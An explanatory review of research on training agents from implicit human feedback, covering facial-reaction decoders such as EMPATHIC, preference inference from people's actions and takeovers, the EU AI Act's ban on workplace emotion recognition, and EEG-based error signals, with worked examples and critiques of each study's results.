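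Cui and colleagues caution that this might be peculiar to their game. Watching a bus hit parked cars is funny, even when each crash costs $5. But research on frustration has found a similar pattern. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared expressions that people acted on request with expressions provoked by a frustrating experience or a delightful video. The acted ones were much easier for a computer to classify. *Acted vs Natural Frustration and Delight*, which describes the same design, reports that people didn't smile in 90% of the cases where they acted frustration, but did smile in 90% of the cases where they were really frustrated. A decoder trained on acted expressions would therefore wrongly learn to treat a smile as a sign that someone isn't frustrated.

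People also smile at robots that make mistakes. *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 201 videos and found that when something went wrong, participants moved their heads a lot but made very few gestures. *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation between Humans and Robots* summarizes this research and adds that participants often smiled and sometimes stopped moving when the error began. In *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction*, smiling and laughing were especially common in the frustrated group.

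The absence of a smile isn't much more informative. *More than just smiling* examined how people's faces express 22 positive emotions. Only eight had a distinctive expression that included a smile. Five, including admiration, had no specific expression. Relief showed in raised eyebrows and a raised chin, so someone whose bus has just avoided a parked car may be pleased without smiling.

A decoder can still use smiles, because a smile's timing or the rest of the face may differ depending on whether the person is pleased or exasperated. But researchers should learn what a smile means from data, as Cui and colleagues did, instead of fixing its meaning in advance.

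### From video to a probability for each reward

The decoder starts from video at 30 frames per second. In every frame, OpenFace, an existing face-analysis program, measures the position and angle of the head and the activity of facial action units, which are standard elementary movements such as raising the inner eyebrow or pulling up the corner of the lips. The decoder subtracts a running average from the head measurements so that it doesn't matter where the person sits, then computes how fast the head is moving back and forth to detect nods and head shakes.

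To cover a longer period without too many input values, the decoder merges groups of consecutive frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement. Its input is a window of these merged frames around an event. In a random search over window sizes and other settings, the best window had 13 merged frames, starting with the one in which the event happened. This window leaves out any anticipation of the event, although the search allowed windows that started earlier. Because the window extends past the event, the decoder's output is always delayed.

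A small neural network turns the window into three probabilities, for rewards of +6, −1 and −5. It has no output for a reward of 0, because the researchers trained it only on steps where the bus hit something. It can therefore estimate how good an event was, but it can't tell whether one happened.

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_{\text{reward}}-\lambda_1\log p_{\text{sign}}+\lambda_2\lVert a-o\rVert$$

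Here $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the probability the network assigns to the true reward, and $p_{\text{sign}}$ is the probability it assigns to the reward's true sign. The vector $a$ contains the authors' annotations of the gestures in the window, and $o$ is the network's prediction of them. The best weights in the search were $\lambda_1=2$ and $\lambda_2=1$.

The sign term adds a larger penalty when the network puts more probability on rewards with the wrong sign. Suppose the bus hits a parked car and the network gives the true reward of −5 a probability of 0.2. If it gives 0.7 to −1 (a bump) and 0.1 to +6 (a passenger), the probability of a negative reward is 0.9, and the first two terms of the loss add up to $1.61+2\times0.105=1.82$. If it gives 0.7 to +6 and 0.1 to −1 instead, the probability of a negative reward is only 0.3, and they add up to $1.61+2\times1.204=4.02$.

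The gesture term gives the network something else to learn from the same videos, which helps because the data set is small. The network needs the annotations only during training. On recordings outside the training set, the full decoder had a lower average loss than versions without the gesture term, without head motion or without action units. A larger network that worked directly on the video did no better than always predicting the overall frequencies of the three rewards, perhaps because there was too little data to train it.

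### Updating the belief about the ranking

The agent combines reactions by updating a belief over candidate reward functions, as described earlier. Here the candidates are the six possible rankings of the three kinds of object, which are worth +6, −1 and −5 in some order, and each starts with a probability of 1/6. Suppose the bus hits an object $o$ and the person's reaction is $x$. The agent multiplies the probability of each ranking $m$ by the probability that the decoder gives to the reward $m(o)$, which is what the object would be worth under that ranking:

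$$b_{\text{new}}(m)\propto b_{\text{old}}(m)\,P(m(o)\mid x)$$

For example, suppose the decoder gives the values +6, −1 and −5 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the bus hits object A, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after it hits object B. The ranking in which A is worth +6 and B is worth −5 has a product of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The products for all six possible rankings add up to 0.71, so the probability of this ranking rises from 1/6 to $0.25/0.71=35\%$.

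| +6 | −1 | −5 | Product | Probability | Probability if +6 was twice as common in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | 0.25 | 35% | 27% |
| A | B | C | 0.15 | 21% | 16% |
| C | A | B | 0.15 | 21% | 33% |
| B | A | C | 0.06 | 8% | 7% |
| C | B | A | 0.06 | 8% | 13% |
| B | C | A | 0.04 | 6% | 4% |

The last column is there because the rule isn't always correct. Bayes' rule calls for the probability of the reaction given the reward, $P(x\mid r)$, but the decoder returns the probability of the reward given the reaction, $P(r\mid x)$. The two are related by

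$$P(x\mid r)\propto\frac{P(r\mid x)}{P(r)}$$

where $P(r)$ is how often reward $r$ occurred among the training events. If the three rewards were equally common, the division changes nothing. If half of the training events were worth +6 and a quarter each −1 and −5, the agent should divide the decoder's outputs by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 before it multiplies them. In the example, this makes C the most likely candidate for +6, so the bus would head for a different object.

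Cui and colleagues justify their rule by assuming that reactions are independent of the ranking, $P(x\mid m)=P(x)$, because the person sees the reward. But seeing the reward only makes reactions independent of the ranking for a given reward. If the bus mostly hits A, someone for whom A is worth 6 will nod more often overall than someone for whom it is worth −5. The assumption is true when the bus hits all three kinds of object equally often.

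The error can build up. Suppose that +6 was twice as common in training as each of the other two rewards, and that someone's face is blank whatever happens. The decoder then returns the training frequencies, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), every time. After five hits on A, the agent would assign a 94% probability to A being worth 6, even though the face gave it no information. The error cancels if the agent hits B and C just as often. But an agent that already favours A will keep driving to A, and each blank look will raise that probability further.

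The damage was probably small in this experiment. The script picked its goals with equal probability, so the three events should have been about equally common in training. They may not have been exactly equal, because the bus had less reason to avoid passengers than other wrong objects. When its goal was roadblocks or parked cars, the script gave a penalty of only 1 for a passenger but 5 for the other wrong object. Anyone with access to the restricted recordings could check, because *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes the reward at every time step.

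The starting probabilities also matter. The researchers gave the agent various wrong or lopsided initial beliefs and tested whether recorded reactions would correct them. The agent found the true ranking in four of six cases. The hardest case started with a 90% belief in the ranking that places passengers correctly but swaps roadblocks and parked cars. This made the wrong ranking 45 times as likely as the right one, and reactions to a bump and a crash are too similar to close that gap quickly. The mistake is fairly harmless, because the bus would still head for passengers.

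### Three tests of the decoder

To test the decoder on the original game, the researchers set aside one episode per participant and trained on the rest. For each person, the agent processed all the reactions in the unseen episode and picked the most likely ranking. Averaged over four rounds of training, the rankings were significantly better than random guesses ($p=0.0024$), though less clearly so without the gesture annotations ($p=0.0207$). So the decoder works, but a simple rule such as counting nods and frowns would be harder to beat than random guessing. The decoder had also trained on other episodes from the same 17 people. In a separate run on the episodes that the researchers had watched, it generally did badly on the participants they had also found hard to read, which suggests that some faces reveal little.

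The researchers also tested the agent live with new people. The agent used each person's reactions to update its belief about the rankings, and followed a nearly optimal policy for the most likely one. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the test was run informally with ten friends in their own homes. They were unpaid and had no chance to practise driving. In nine of the ten sessions the agent earned more than a random policy would, and in seven it ended with the highest probability on rankings that lead to optimal behaviour.

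Seven out of ten would be unlikely by chance. Two of the six rankings put passengers first, so an agent that learned nothing would choose one of them about one time in three, and would do so in seven or more of ten sessions only about 2% of the time. However, the belief settled firmly on those two rankings in only three sessions. The researchers suspect that the lack of pay and practice made the results worse, but friends of the researchers may have guessed what the study was about and reacted more visibly than strangers would. The paper and its short companion, *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues), both describe the result as moderate support, which seems right.

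The last test applied the decoder to a different task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm that was supposed to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can it binned and lost $1 for any other object. Each participant saw seven of eight recorded movements, all under 20 seconds long. Moving an object takes longer than the decoder's window, so the researchers used only its estimate of whether things were going well or badly, and averaged this over the whole movement and then over all the participants. The resulting ranking of the eight movements matched their true payoffs fairly well ($\tau=0.70$, $p=0.034$). The three highest-scoring movements all involved a can.

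This is encouraging, because the decoder had not been trained on reactions to a robot arm. But eight movements are very few, and the decoder had already been trained on these participants' faces. The live test used new people but kept the old task, so neither test shows that the decoder would work for a new person and a new task together, as a robot sold to the public would require. Averaging over people and time also makes the problem easier. It gives one score per movement, which is enough to choose between movements but not to identify which part of a movement was wrong.

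Each test was also short, and the decoder has no memory beyond its window. Reactions can fade over longer periods. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recorded 72 people playing six games of *Space Invaders* with a small humanoid robot. In games three and four, the robot crossed to the person's side of the screen three times per game to help. People's faces moved significantly more during the first of these visits than during the last. They moved even less in games five and six, when the robot came over only once, at the end. In a second study, 40 people sat for a robot photographer, and their expressiveness declined slightly over 24 robot actions, though with a lot of unexplained variation.

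These participants were also rating the robot, so they weren't only watching, and the robot's visits weren't identical. Still, the fading is a problem for a decoder that receives only a few seconds of data at a time, because it may classify habituation as indifference. The advantage model also predicts roughly this fading once people expect the robot's help.

### The targets that could not be decoded

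Cui and colleagues also tried to decode six targets other than reward. Four were the action value and the advantage, each computed under both the optimal policy and the bus's scripted policy. The other two were the optimality label and a measure of surprise, which they defined as the action value under the scripted policy minus the action value under the optimal policy.

All six attempts failed because the network overfitted, meaning it memorised its training examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones. As soon as its error on the training recordings began to fall, its error on other recordings began to rise, and it never did better on those than predicting the average label every time.

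They conjecture that neighbouring moments look alike but have different labels, which they call time-aliasing. Suppose the bus turns away from a passenger (an advantage of −2) and on the next step makes the best move available (an advantage of 0). The viewer's face barely changes between the two steps, and the decoder's windows overlap almost completely. If the network can't distinguish the windows, the best it can do is predict −1 for both. It can get closer on the training recordings by memorising an accidental difference, such as a blink, but this doesn't help with anyone else. The reward decoder had less of this problem because it used only the steps where the bus hit something, which are usually some time apart.

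The explanation is plausible, but a network would overfit in the same way if faces contained no information about these targets, or if the labels were wrong. The labels may be wrong because the researchers computed the optimal policy on a frozen map, where objects neither disappear nor return, and treated the game as endless although it stopped after 200 steps. The paper's formula for the action value under the script also uses the value of the optimal policy for everything after the first step. Computed that way, it would equal the optimal action value, and surprise would always be zero. This is probably a misprint, since the researchers say they estimated values by simulating the rest of the episode. Even correctly computed labels might not match what observers expected, because observers didn't know the script. Someone who believed their chosen vehicle was trying to find passengers would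 have expected it to do better.

Comparing the decoders doesn't show that faces express reward rather than advantage. The reward decoder's task was easier because it covered only the steps with a hit, while the other decoders' tasks covered every step. The targets also mostly agree at steps with a hit. Hitting a parked car gives a reward of −5 and is also a bad action with a negative advantage, so a frown could express either.

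A first check would be to retrain the reward decoder on all steps, including those with zero reward. If it then overfits as the other decoders do, the cause is the choice of steps rather than the choice of target. Training the other decoders only on steps with nonzero reward would be less informative, because picking up a passenger is nearly always optimal and hitting a parked car almost never is. A decoder for optimality could therefore succeed just by recognising the reward.

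The bus's changes of goal offer a better test. When the bus turns away from a passenger and heads for a parked car, it hasn't yet gained or lost any reward, but the action is clearly bad. The bus has a 10% chance of picking a goal again at each step, and the new goal differs from the old one two-thirds of the time, so there should be about 13 changes in each 200-step episode, or nearly 700 in all 51 episodes. Some wouldn't alter the bus's next move, but researchers could select those that do and are far enough apart for the windows not to overlap. If a decoder could tell good changes from bad ones, faces would have to express something beyond the immediate reward. The published recordings include an optimality label for every step as well as the reward, so a first attempt would need no new labels.

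A new experiment could remove the overlap by having the bus pause for several seconds after each decision. It could also separate the targets by including steps where they differ. Suppose the bus can crash through a roadblock, at a cost of $1, to reach a passenger who is about to leave. The reward for that step is −1, but the action is the best one available. If an observer who understands the game frowns at the crash, they are reacting to the reward. If they nod, they are considering what the crash lets the bus do next.

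## Other experiments with faces and with people's own actions

Participants in the EMPATHIC experiment only watched, and nobody asked them to teach. Other studies that use faces have usually changed one of these conditions. Some asked people to train an agent, in several cases with deliberate facial expressions. Others had people play or cook with the agent, which makes faces harder to interpret but adds evidence, because people's actions in a shared task reveal something about what they want.

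### Teaching with facial expressions

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) used the user's face to predict future reward. In their task, which was inspired by prosthetic arms, a simulated hand had to choose the grip the user wanted for an object, then move forward and grasp it. When the hand did something wrong, the user pressed a button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the hand back to the start. All other rewards were 0 and future rewards were not discounted, so the value of an action was −5 times the expected number of presses from then on.

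The researchers compared two agents that learned action values from these presses. The ordinary agent received the current grip and object as input, while the face-valuing agent received only the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. If one of five grips is right and the user smiles only at that one, moving forward brings a penalty of at least 5 after a blank look and none after a smile. Changing the grip brings no penalty, so the face-valuing agent should keep changing it until the user smiles, and it learned to do this.

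With five grips and a new object in every episode, the ordinary agent needed 623.6 button presses over 15 episodes and the face-valuing agent needed 137.4, averaged over five runs. With only two grips, the ordinary agent did better, because it could quickly learn the few correct combinations.

The larger result is less impressive than it looks. The ordinary agent identified each object by an arbitrary label, which was useless for an object it had never encountered. The face-valuing agent saw the user's reaction before it made its mistake, and a "go ahead" button might have worked just as well. The face-valuing agent also never learned which grip suits which object, so it would need to see the user's face at every grasp. All the data came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions, so the smiles were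 effectively explicit feedback.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) treated a facial expression as an immediate judgment. Their agent learns action values from the task's reward and a separate model $\hat H$ from the person's feedback. It adds the two when choosing an action, which is the action biasing described earlier. The weight on $\hat H$ shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps.

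In a demonstration, a small robot car drove through a maze while a camera filmed a person's face. An existing classifier labeled the person's expression as one of eight types, and a fixed table converted each label to feedback. Happiness counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but Arakawa and colleagues report that the car still learned well.

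If these errors are equally common in both directions, they slow learning but don't mislead the agent. However, the 15% covers only mistakes in recognising the expression. The table can also give the wrong sign, since people also smile when things go wrong. If a third of smiles follow bad moves, the sign the car receives after a smile matches the person's opinion only $0.85\times\tfrac23+0.15\times\tfrac13=62\%$ of the time.

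The paper gives no figures for the car's performance. Its comparisons between algorithms used simulated observers, which gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its goal on a grid and −1 otherwise, with a delay of up to two steps. DQN-TAMER did best in these tests. It also kept improving after the feedback stopped, whereas Deep TAMER, which learns only from feedback, did not. Adding the feedback to the reward helped only when the feedback was not delayed. Poole and Lee doubt that a rule based on distance represents people well, because human feedback tends to be positive, depends on the agent's policy and changes over time.

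### Does it matter whether people mean to use their faces?

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, spent up to 15 minutes training TAMER agents to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. The study compared trainers who were told that happy and sad expressions would count as reward and punishment, alongside key presses, with trainers who were not told this, but the agents learned only from the key presses. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of family members or friends training in the same room.

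The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video around each key press, whether the press was positive or negative. Its target was the trainer's explicit judgment rather than a quantity computed from the game. They tested the network on people whose videos were not in its training data.

| Told to use their faces | Leaderboard | Trainers | Positive presses recognised | Negative presses recognised | Overall accuracy |
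|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| No | Yes | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing scored about 50%. The instruction raised accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points and the leaderboard raised it by 7 or 8, so caring about the result seems to make a face at least as readable as trying to be expressive. If errors were independent, an agent learning from the first group would need about 19 reactions to each of two actions before the gap between their averages was twice its standard error, compared with about 5 for the last group.

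Even the trainers in the first group were concentrating on teaching, not merely reacting, and each key press marked a moment when they had an opinion to express. A decoder for spontaneous reactions would have to detect such moments without the key presses.

The researchers then replayed the recorded training sessions with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In the first three groups, agents that learned from the predictions did only a little better than agents that learned from random feedback. In the last group, agents that learned from the predictions scored about 10, compared with about 20 for those that learned from the true signs of the key presses. Both scores are low, since finishing a single level earns 100 points. The replay followed the path of an agent that had learned from key presses, so no trainer reacted to an agent that was learning from their face.

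Decoding the sign of the feedback perfectly wouldn't have been enough either. Partway through, many trainers moved on to harder lessons, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points, and the agents' scores fell. Agents that learned from the original feedback, in which several quick presses counted as a stronger signal, later recovered, but those that learned from the true signs alone did not. This suggests that a decoder should estimate how good an action was, as an advantage decoder would, and not only whether the person approved.

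### Faces during a shared task

In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, by Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), people had their own task and weren't told to teach. Players recruited online shot at invaders in two games while webcams filmed their faces. A computer-controlled ship beside them came over to help twice during one game and only near the end of the other. The researchers didn't tell players whether this ship was a partner or a rival. Of the 194 players in the final data, 116 preferred the late help, 50 preferred the early help and 28 had no preference.

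Four standard classifiers predicted this overall preference rather than the quality of a single step. Their inputs were survey answers given after each game, with and without measurements of the player's face, head and gaze. The table shows F1 scores, which balance false alarms against misses, averaged over the three possible answers. Always guessing the most common answer scores 0.25.

| Classifier | Survey | Survey and nonverbal signals | Best score with game or personal data as well |
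|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Nonverbal signals helped three classifiers and hurt one. The gains are small, and part of them may come from how the researchers chose which scores to report. They reported the best result for each kind of input, but they tried the survey answers in 4 forms and the nonverbal data in 20. Even if the faces had contained no information, the best of 20 attempts would probably have beaten the best of 4. A fairer test would choose the form using some players' data and measure the score on other players.

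The benefit of adding information about the game is plausible, though, since a player's face alone doesn't show whether they winced at the other ship stealing a target or at losing a life.

A person's reactions also depend on what happened earlier in the session. Candon and colleagues found in the REACT recordings that people's faces moved less as they got used to a robot. This is a problem for a fixed decoder. Suppose a decoder reports approval whenever some measure of a person's expression exceeds 1. Early on, the measure is normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 after good actions and 0.5 after bad ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The decoder then reports approval after 84% of good actions and 16% of bad ones. If reactions later fade to a third of their size while the noise stays the same, it reports approval after only 16% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, so a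 good action first tried late in the session looks no better than a bad one tried at the start.

To handle reactions that fade over a session, a system can re-estimate the error rates as the session goes on or give the decoder a record of the interaction so far. Correcting only for elapsed time may not be enough. With the robot photographer, people became more expressive during the four robot actions before each photograph, even though their expressiveness declined overall. Scaling reactions by their recent average would undo the fading, but it would also hide a real change in how pleased the person is. REACT shows that the problem is likely, but it measured total facial movement, which doesn't distinguish pleasure from annoyance, so it doesn't show how large the problem would be for a particular decoder.

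### Learning preferences from what people do

People working with a robot choose their actions to get the job done, not to teach the robot. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIE, a method that combines these actions with deliberate button presses. In the test task, a robot arm fetches pizza ingredients and a person puts them on the pizza. Both know the recipe, but only the person knows their own preferences, such as whether the cheese goes on before the sauce or how many ingredients may be on the worktop at once.

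The method first assumes that the person's preferences apply to both partners. The human $H$ and the robot $R$ have separate reward functions with the same weights $w$:

$$R_H(s,a)=G_H(s,a)+k\,w^\top\phi_H(s,a),\qquad R_R(s,a)=G_R(s,a)+k\,w^\top\phi_R(s,a)$$

Here $G$ is the known reward for progress on the pizza, $\phi$ lists the features that preferences may depend on, and $k$ sets how much preferences count. The robot has to estimate the weights $w$, which are eight numbers in this task. Because the weights are shared, someone who puts the cheese on first also provides evidence that the robot should fetch the cheese first.

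The method then models the person as noisily rational, which means that they usually pick the better action but sometimes don't:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta R_H(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta R_H(s,a')}}$$

The rationality setting $\beta$ determines how often the person chooses the worse action. If adding cheese is worth 1 more than adding sauce, the person adds the cheese 52% of the time when $\beta=0.1$, 73% when $\beta=1$ and almost always when $\beta=10$.

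Finally, PIE puts both kinds of feedback into the same form. Each piece of feedback $i$ divides the available actions into an accepted set $F_i^+$ and a rejected set $F_i^-$. When the person acts, their own action is accepted and the alternatives they passed up are rejected. When they press the button for approval, the robot's action is accepted and its alternatives are rejected, and the button for disapproval does the reverse. The likelihood of all the feedback is

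$$\mathcal L(w)=\prod_i\frac{\sum_{a\in F_i^+}e^{\beta_i R_i(s_i,a)}}{\sum_{a\in F_i^+\cup F_i^-}e^{\beta_i R_i(s_i,a)}}$$

where $R_i$ is $R_H$ for the person's actions and $R_R$ for button presses, and $\beta_i$ can differ between the two. The program starts from several guesses for $w$, improves each of them by gradient ascent and averages the results.

For example, suppose the person wants either cheese or sauce first, by a margin of 1 in each case, and $\beta=1$. They add cheese when they could have added sauce. This choice has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so it multiplies the odds of the first by 2.7. If the robot then fetches cheese instead of sauce and the person presses the approval button, the odds rise by the same factor. If the odds started even, the probability that the person wants cheese first is now 88%.

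PIE treats the person's action as evidence of one-step reward. In the example at the beginning, someone who chose L over R to get a reward of 6 on the next step would appear to prefer an immediate reward of 0 to one of 1. The researchers consider this acceptable for pizzas because the actions are large steps with frequent rewards, but they say that tasks with rare rewards would need action values instead.

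In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with button presses alone and 0.24 with actions alone. The simulated people acted exactly according to the model and judged the robot correctly at every step.

The researchers also gave the robot a wrong value for the rationality of the person's actions. The final error rose significantly, especially when the person was less rational than the robot assumed, because the robot then treated mistakes as strong evidence of what the person wanted. In the cheese example, suppose someone who wants cheese first absent-mindedly adds sauce. A robot that assumes $\beta=1$ divides the odds of "cheese first" by 2.7, whereas one that assumes $\beta=10$ divides them by about 22,000. A wrong value for button presses mattered less, raising the average error from 0.10 to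 0.12.

The researchers then tested the method with 21 people, who each made three pizzas with a real robot. Each person first chose a preference from a set, so the researchers knew which preference the method should find. Each person also made a practice pizza, which the researchers used to fit that person's two rationality settings. The robot ignored preferences while it worked, and the program learned from the recordings afterwards.

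| Feedback used | Average error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Person's own actions | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The effect of the type of feedback on the weights was not significant ($p=0.07$), and the researchers advise caution. Actions alone did slightly better than the combination on how often the robot would do the wrong thing, which matters more to a user. At most, this suggests that people's ordinary actions may be about as informative as their button presses, which is still useful because the actions take no extra effort. All the errors were much larger than in the simulation, though people made only three pizzas instead of ten. It is also unknown how people would behave with a robot that adapts to them as they work. They might start to rely on it, or change the order of their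 own actions to suit it, and then their actions would no longer reflect only their preferences.

### Choices and takeovers

PIE is an instance of a more general idea. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that many kinds of behaviour can count as choices, often implicit, that a person makes according to the reward they have in mind. Their examples include demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and turning it off. To interpret a push, a program could list what else the person might have done, such as leaving the robot alone, and work out which rewards would make the push the better option.

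Modeling a person as noisily rational works best when they had alternatives and picked one for its consequences. People usually don't choose to wince, so the model is less justified for a wince than for picking up the cheese. The inference also depends on which alternatives the program includes. If the person pushed the robot away because they couldn't reach the off switch, a program that includes switching it off as an option would wrongly infer that they wanted it to keep running.

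A takeover, in which a person seizes control from a robot or a self-driving car, is usually meant to prevent an accident, but it also clearly shows that the person disliked where things were heading. Conventional imitation learning copies what the expert does after taking over, whereas *RLIF* (2023) derives a reward from the decision to intervene, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers. Suppose a takeover earns −1, all other steps earn 0 and $\gamma=0.9$. A mistake that leads to a takeover two steps later then has a return of $-0.9^2=-0.81$, so the agent learns to avoid the mistake as well as the moment of the takeover. The expert doesn't have to be a perfect driver, as long as they can tell when things are going wrong.

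This reward has no positive circuits because it is never above zero. But a car that stays parked also gets zero, unless the person takes over when it fails to move. A car also gets zero if nobody notices its mistakes. The agent has to act in the world while it is still learning, perhaps with a safety driver, and its learning algorithm must handle a mixture of its own experience and the expert's. An existing algorithm handled this mixture without modification.

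### The European ban on inferring emotions

The law also limits which of these signals a product can use. Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. Since February 2025, the ban has covered selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act doesn't prohibit all emotion recognition, so a robot that reads faces in a private home is outside this ban.

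The European Commission's guidelines narrow the ban further. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, physical states such as pain or fatigue, or a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice. The guidelines also distinguish detecting an expression from interpreting it. For example, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, detecting that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is.

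A classifier like the one in DQN-TAMER, which labels faces as happy, angry or sad, would therefore be illegal in a European factory or school unless an exception applied. Methods that learn from takeovers or from the order in which someone adds ingredients don't infer emotions. A decoder that estimates reward directly from facial movements is harder to classify. It doesn't label emotions, but if it works because pleased people look different from annoyed ones, a regulator could reasonably say that it infers emotion.

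## Brain recordings as a training signal

Someone who is paralysed may be unable to frown, nod or reach for an object, but their brain still responds when a robot does something wrong. Using that response as feedback requires a cap or headband to record it and a decoder trained to detect it. Researchers have tried two kinds of recording, which differ mainly in speed.

### Electrical activity and blood flow

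Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages that arise when many brain cells receive signals at the same time. Poole and Lee explain that EEG captures changes within milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where in the brain they happen. When a person notices an error, the average recording shows a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive peak after 200 to 500 milliseconds, a pattern called the error-related potential. Single recordings are noisy, so a decoder has to detect the pattern statistically.

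Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the forehead to track blood oxygen, which changes with activity in the prefrontal cortex beneath. It tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely, but blood oxygen takes 5 to 7 seconds to respond to brain activity.

If an agent acts every 1.5 seconds, the error-related potential measured by EEG is over before the next action, whereas the blood-flow response measured by fNIRS arrives after three or four more actions. EEG is therefore better suited to detecting single wrong moves, and fNIRS to slower judgments, such as whether an attempt is going well.

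Like the P300, an error-related potential may reflect surprise rather than disapproval. Fava, Villani and Sabattini define this potential in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals* as a response to an unexpected action by an interacting agent.

### Early tests with robots and games

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues decoded error-related potentials live to control a Baxter robot as it chose between two objects. The loop was closed, but correcting a choice doesn't by itself teach the robot a better policy.

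*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used the signal for reinforcement learning. Five people watched an agent play three simple grid games. In the maze game, the decoder gave a randomly chosen mistake a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct move 89% of the time. A decoder trained on a different game, in which a cart catches falling eggs, did so in the maze 81% of the time.

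Xu and colleagues then compared two ways of using the decoder. In the first, the agent received feedback on every step of its training, about 2,070 steps on average. In the second, people watched 20 games, about 506 steps, before training began, and the agent learned from a reward function fitted to their responses. The second method needed 76% less feedback, and they report that it made training 2.25 times as fast as learning without feedback. Each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game, enough for at most 600 actions, so the first method presumably reused recorded responses.

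The decoder recognised 77% of moves into a wrong cell but only 72% of mistakes that left the agent where it was. A learner could therefore come to favour bumping into walls over taking wrong turns, because bumping into a wall seems to trigger an error response in people's brains less often.

### A simulated arm and replayed EEG

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* applied this idea to a harder task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and carry it across a cluttered table without hitting anything. The decoder was EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, which converts two seconds of recording into a probability $p$ that the person noticed an error. The brain-based reward is

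$$r_{\text{EEG}}=1-p$$

For example, an 80% probability of an error response gives a reward of 0.2, and a 10% probability gives 0.9. The agent multiplied this reward by a weight and added it to a sparse task reward, which gave a positive reward only for success and a penalty for collisions. The researchers compared this agent with agents that received either the sparse reward alone or a dense, hand-made reward for staying close to an ideal path. The table shows averages over the last third of training.

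| Reward | Success rate | Ideal path length divided by actual length | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sparse and EEG | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The paper calls the results with EEG "comparable" to those with the dense reward, which is generous, since the arm succeeded 28% less often with EEG and took longer paths. The difference could be due to chance. The standard deviations were 0.39 with EEG and 0.45 with the dense reward, so if the dense average comes from five independent training runs, its standard error is about 0.2. But failing to show a difference doesn't show that the two rewards work equally well. The improvement of EEG over the sparse reward is much clearer.

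The paper attributes the longer paths to people's preference for keeping the arm well clear of obstacles. However, the people whose EEG it used never saw the arm. Their recordings came from an earlier experiment, reported in Ehrlich and Cheng's *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (2018). In that experiment, a white square appeared at the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot then turned its head towards the square or, in a scripted error, away from it. Each person completed 500 trials with the robot and 500 with a moving cursor in its place. Scripted errors occurred in 20% of trials in half the blocks and in 50% in the other half.

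Ehrlich and Cheng recruited 13 people and analysed 11, excluding one with corrupted data and one on medication. The later paper used 12, so it may have included the person on medication. In the original analysis, decoders recognised the robot's errors with 69.0% average accuracy and the cursor's with 90.6%. Using a decoder from one task on the other lowered its accuracy significantly, and Ehrlich and Cheng advise against it. Xu and colleagues got a more encouraging result, but their games looked much more alike.

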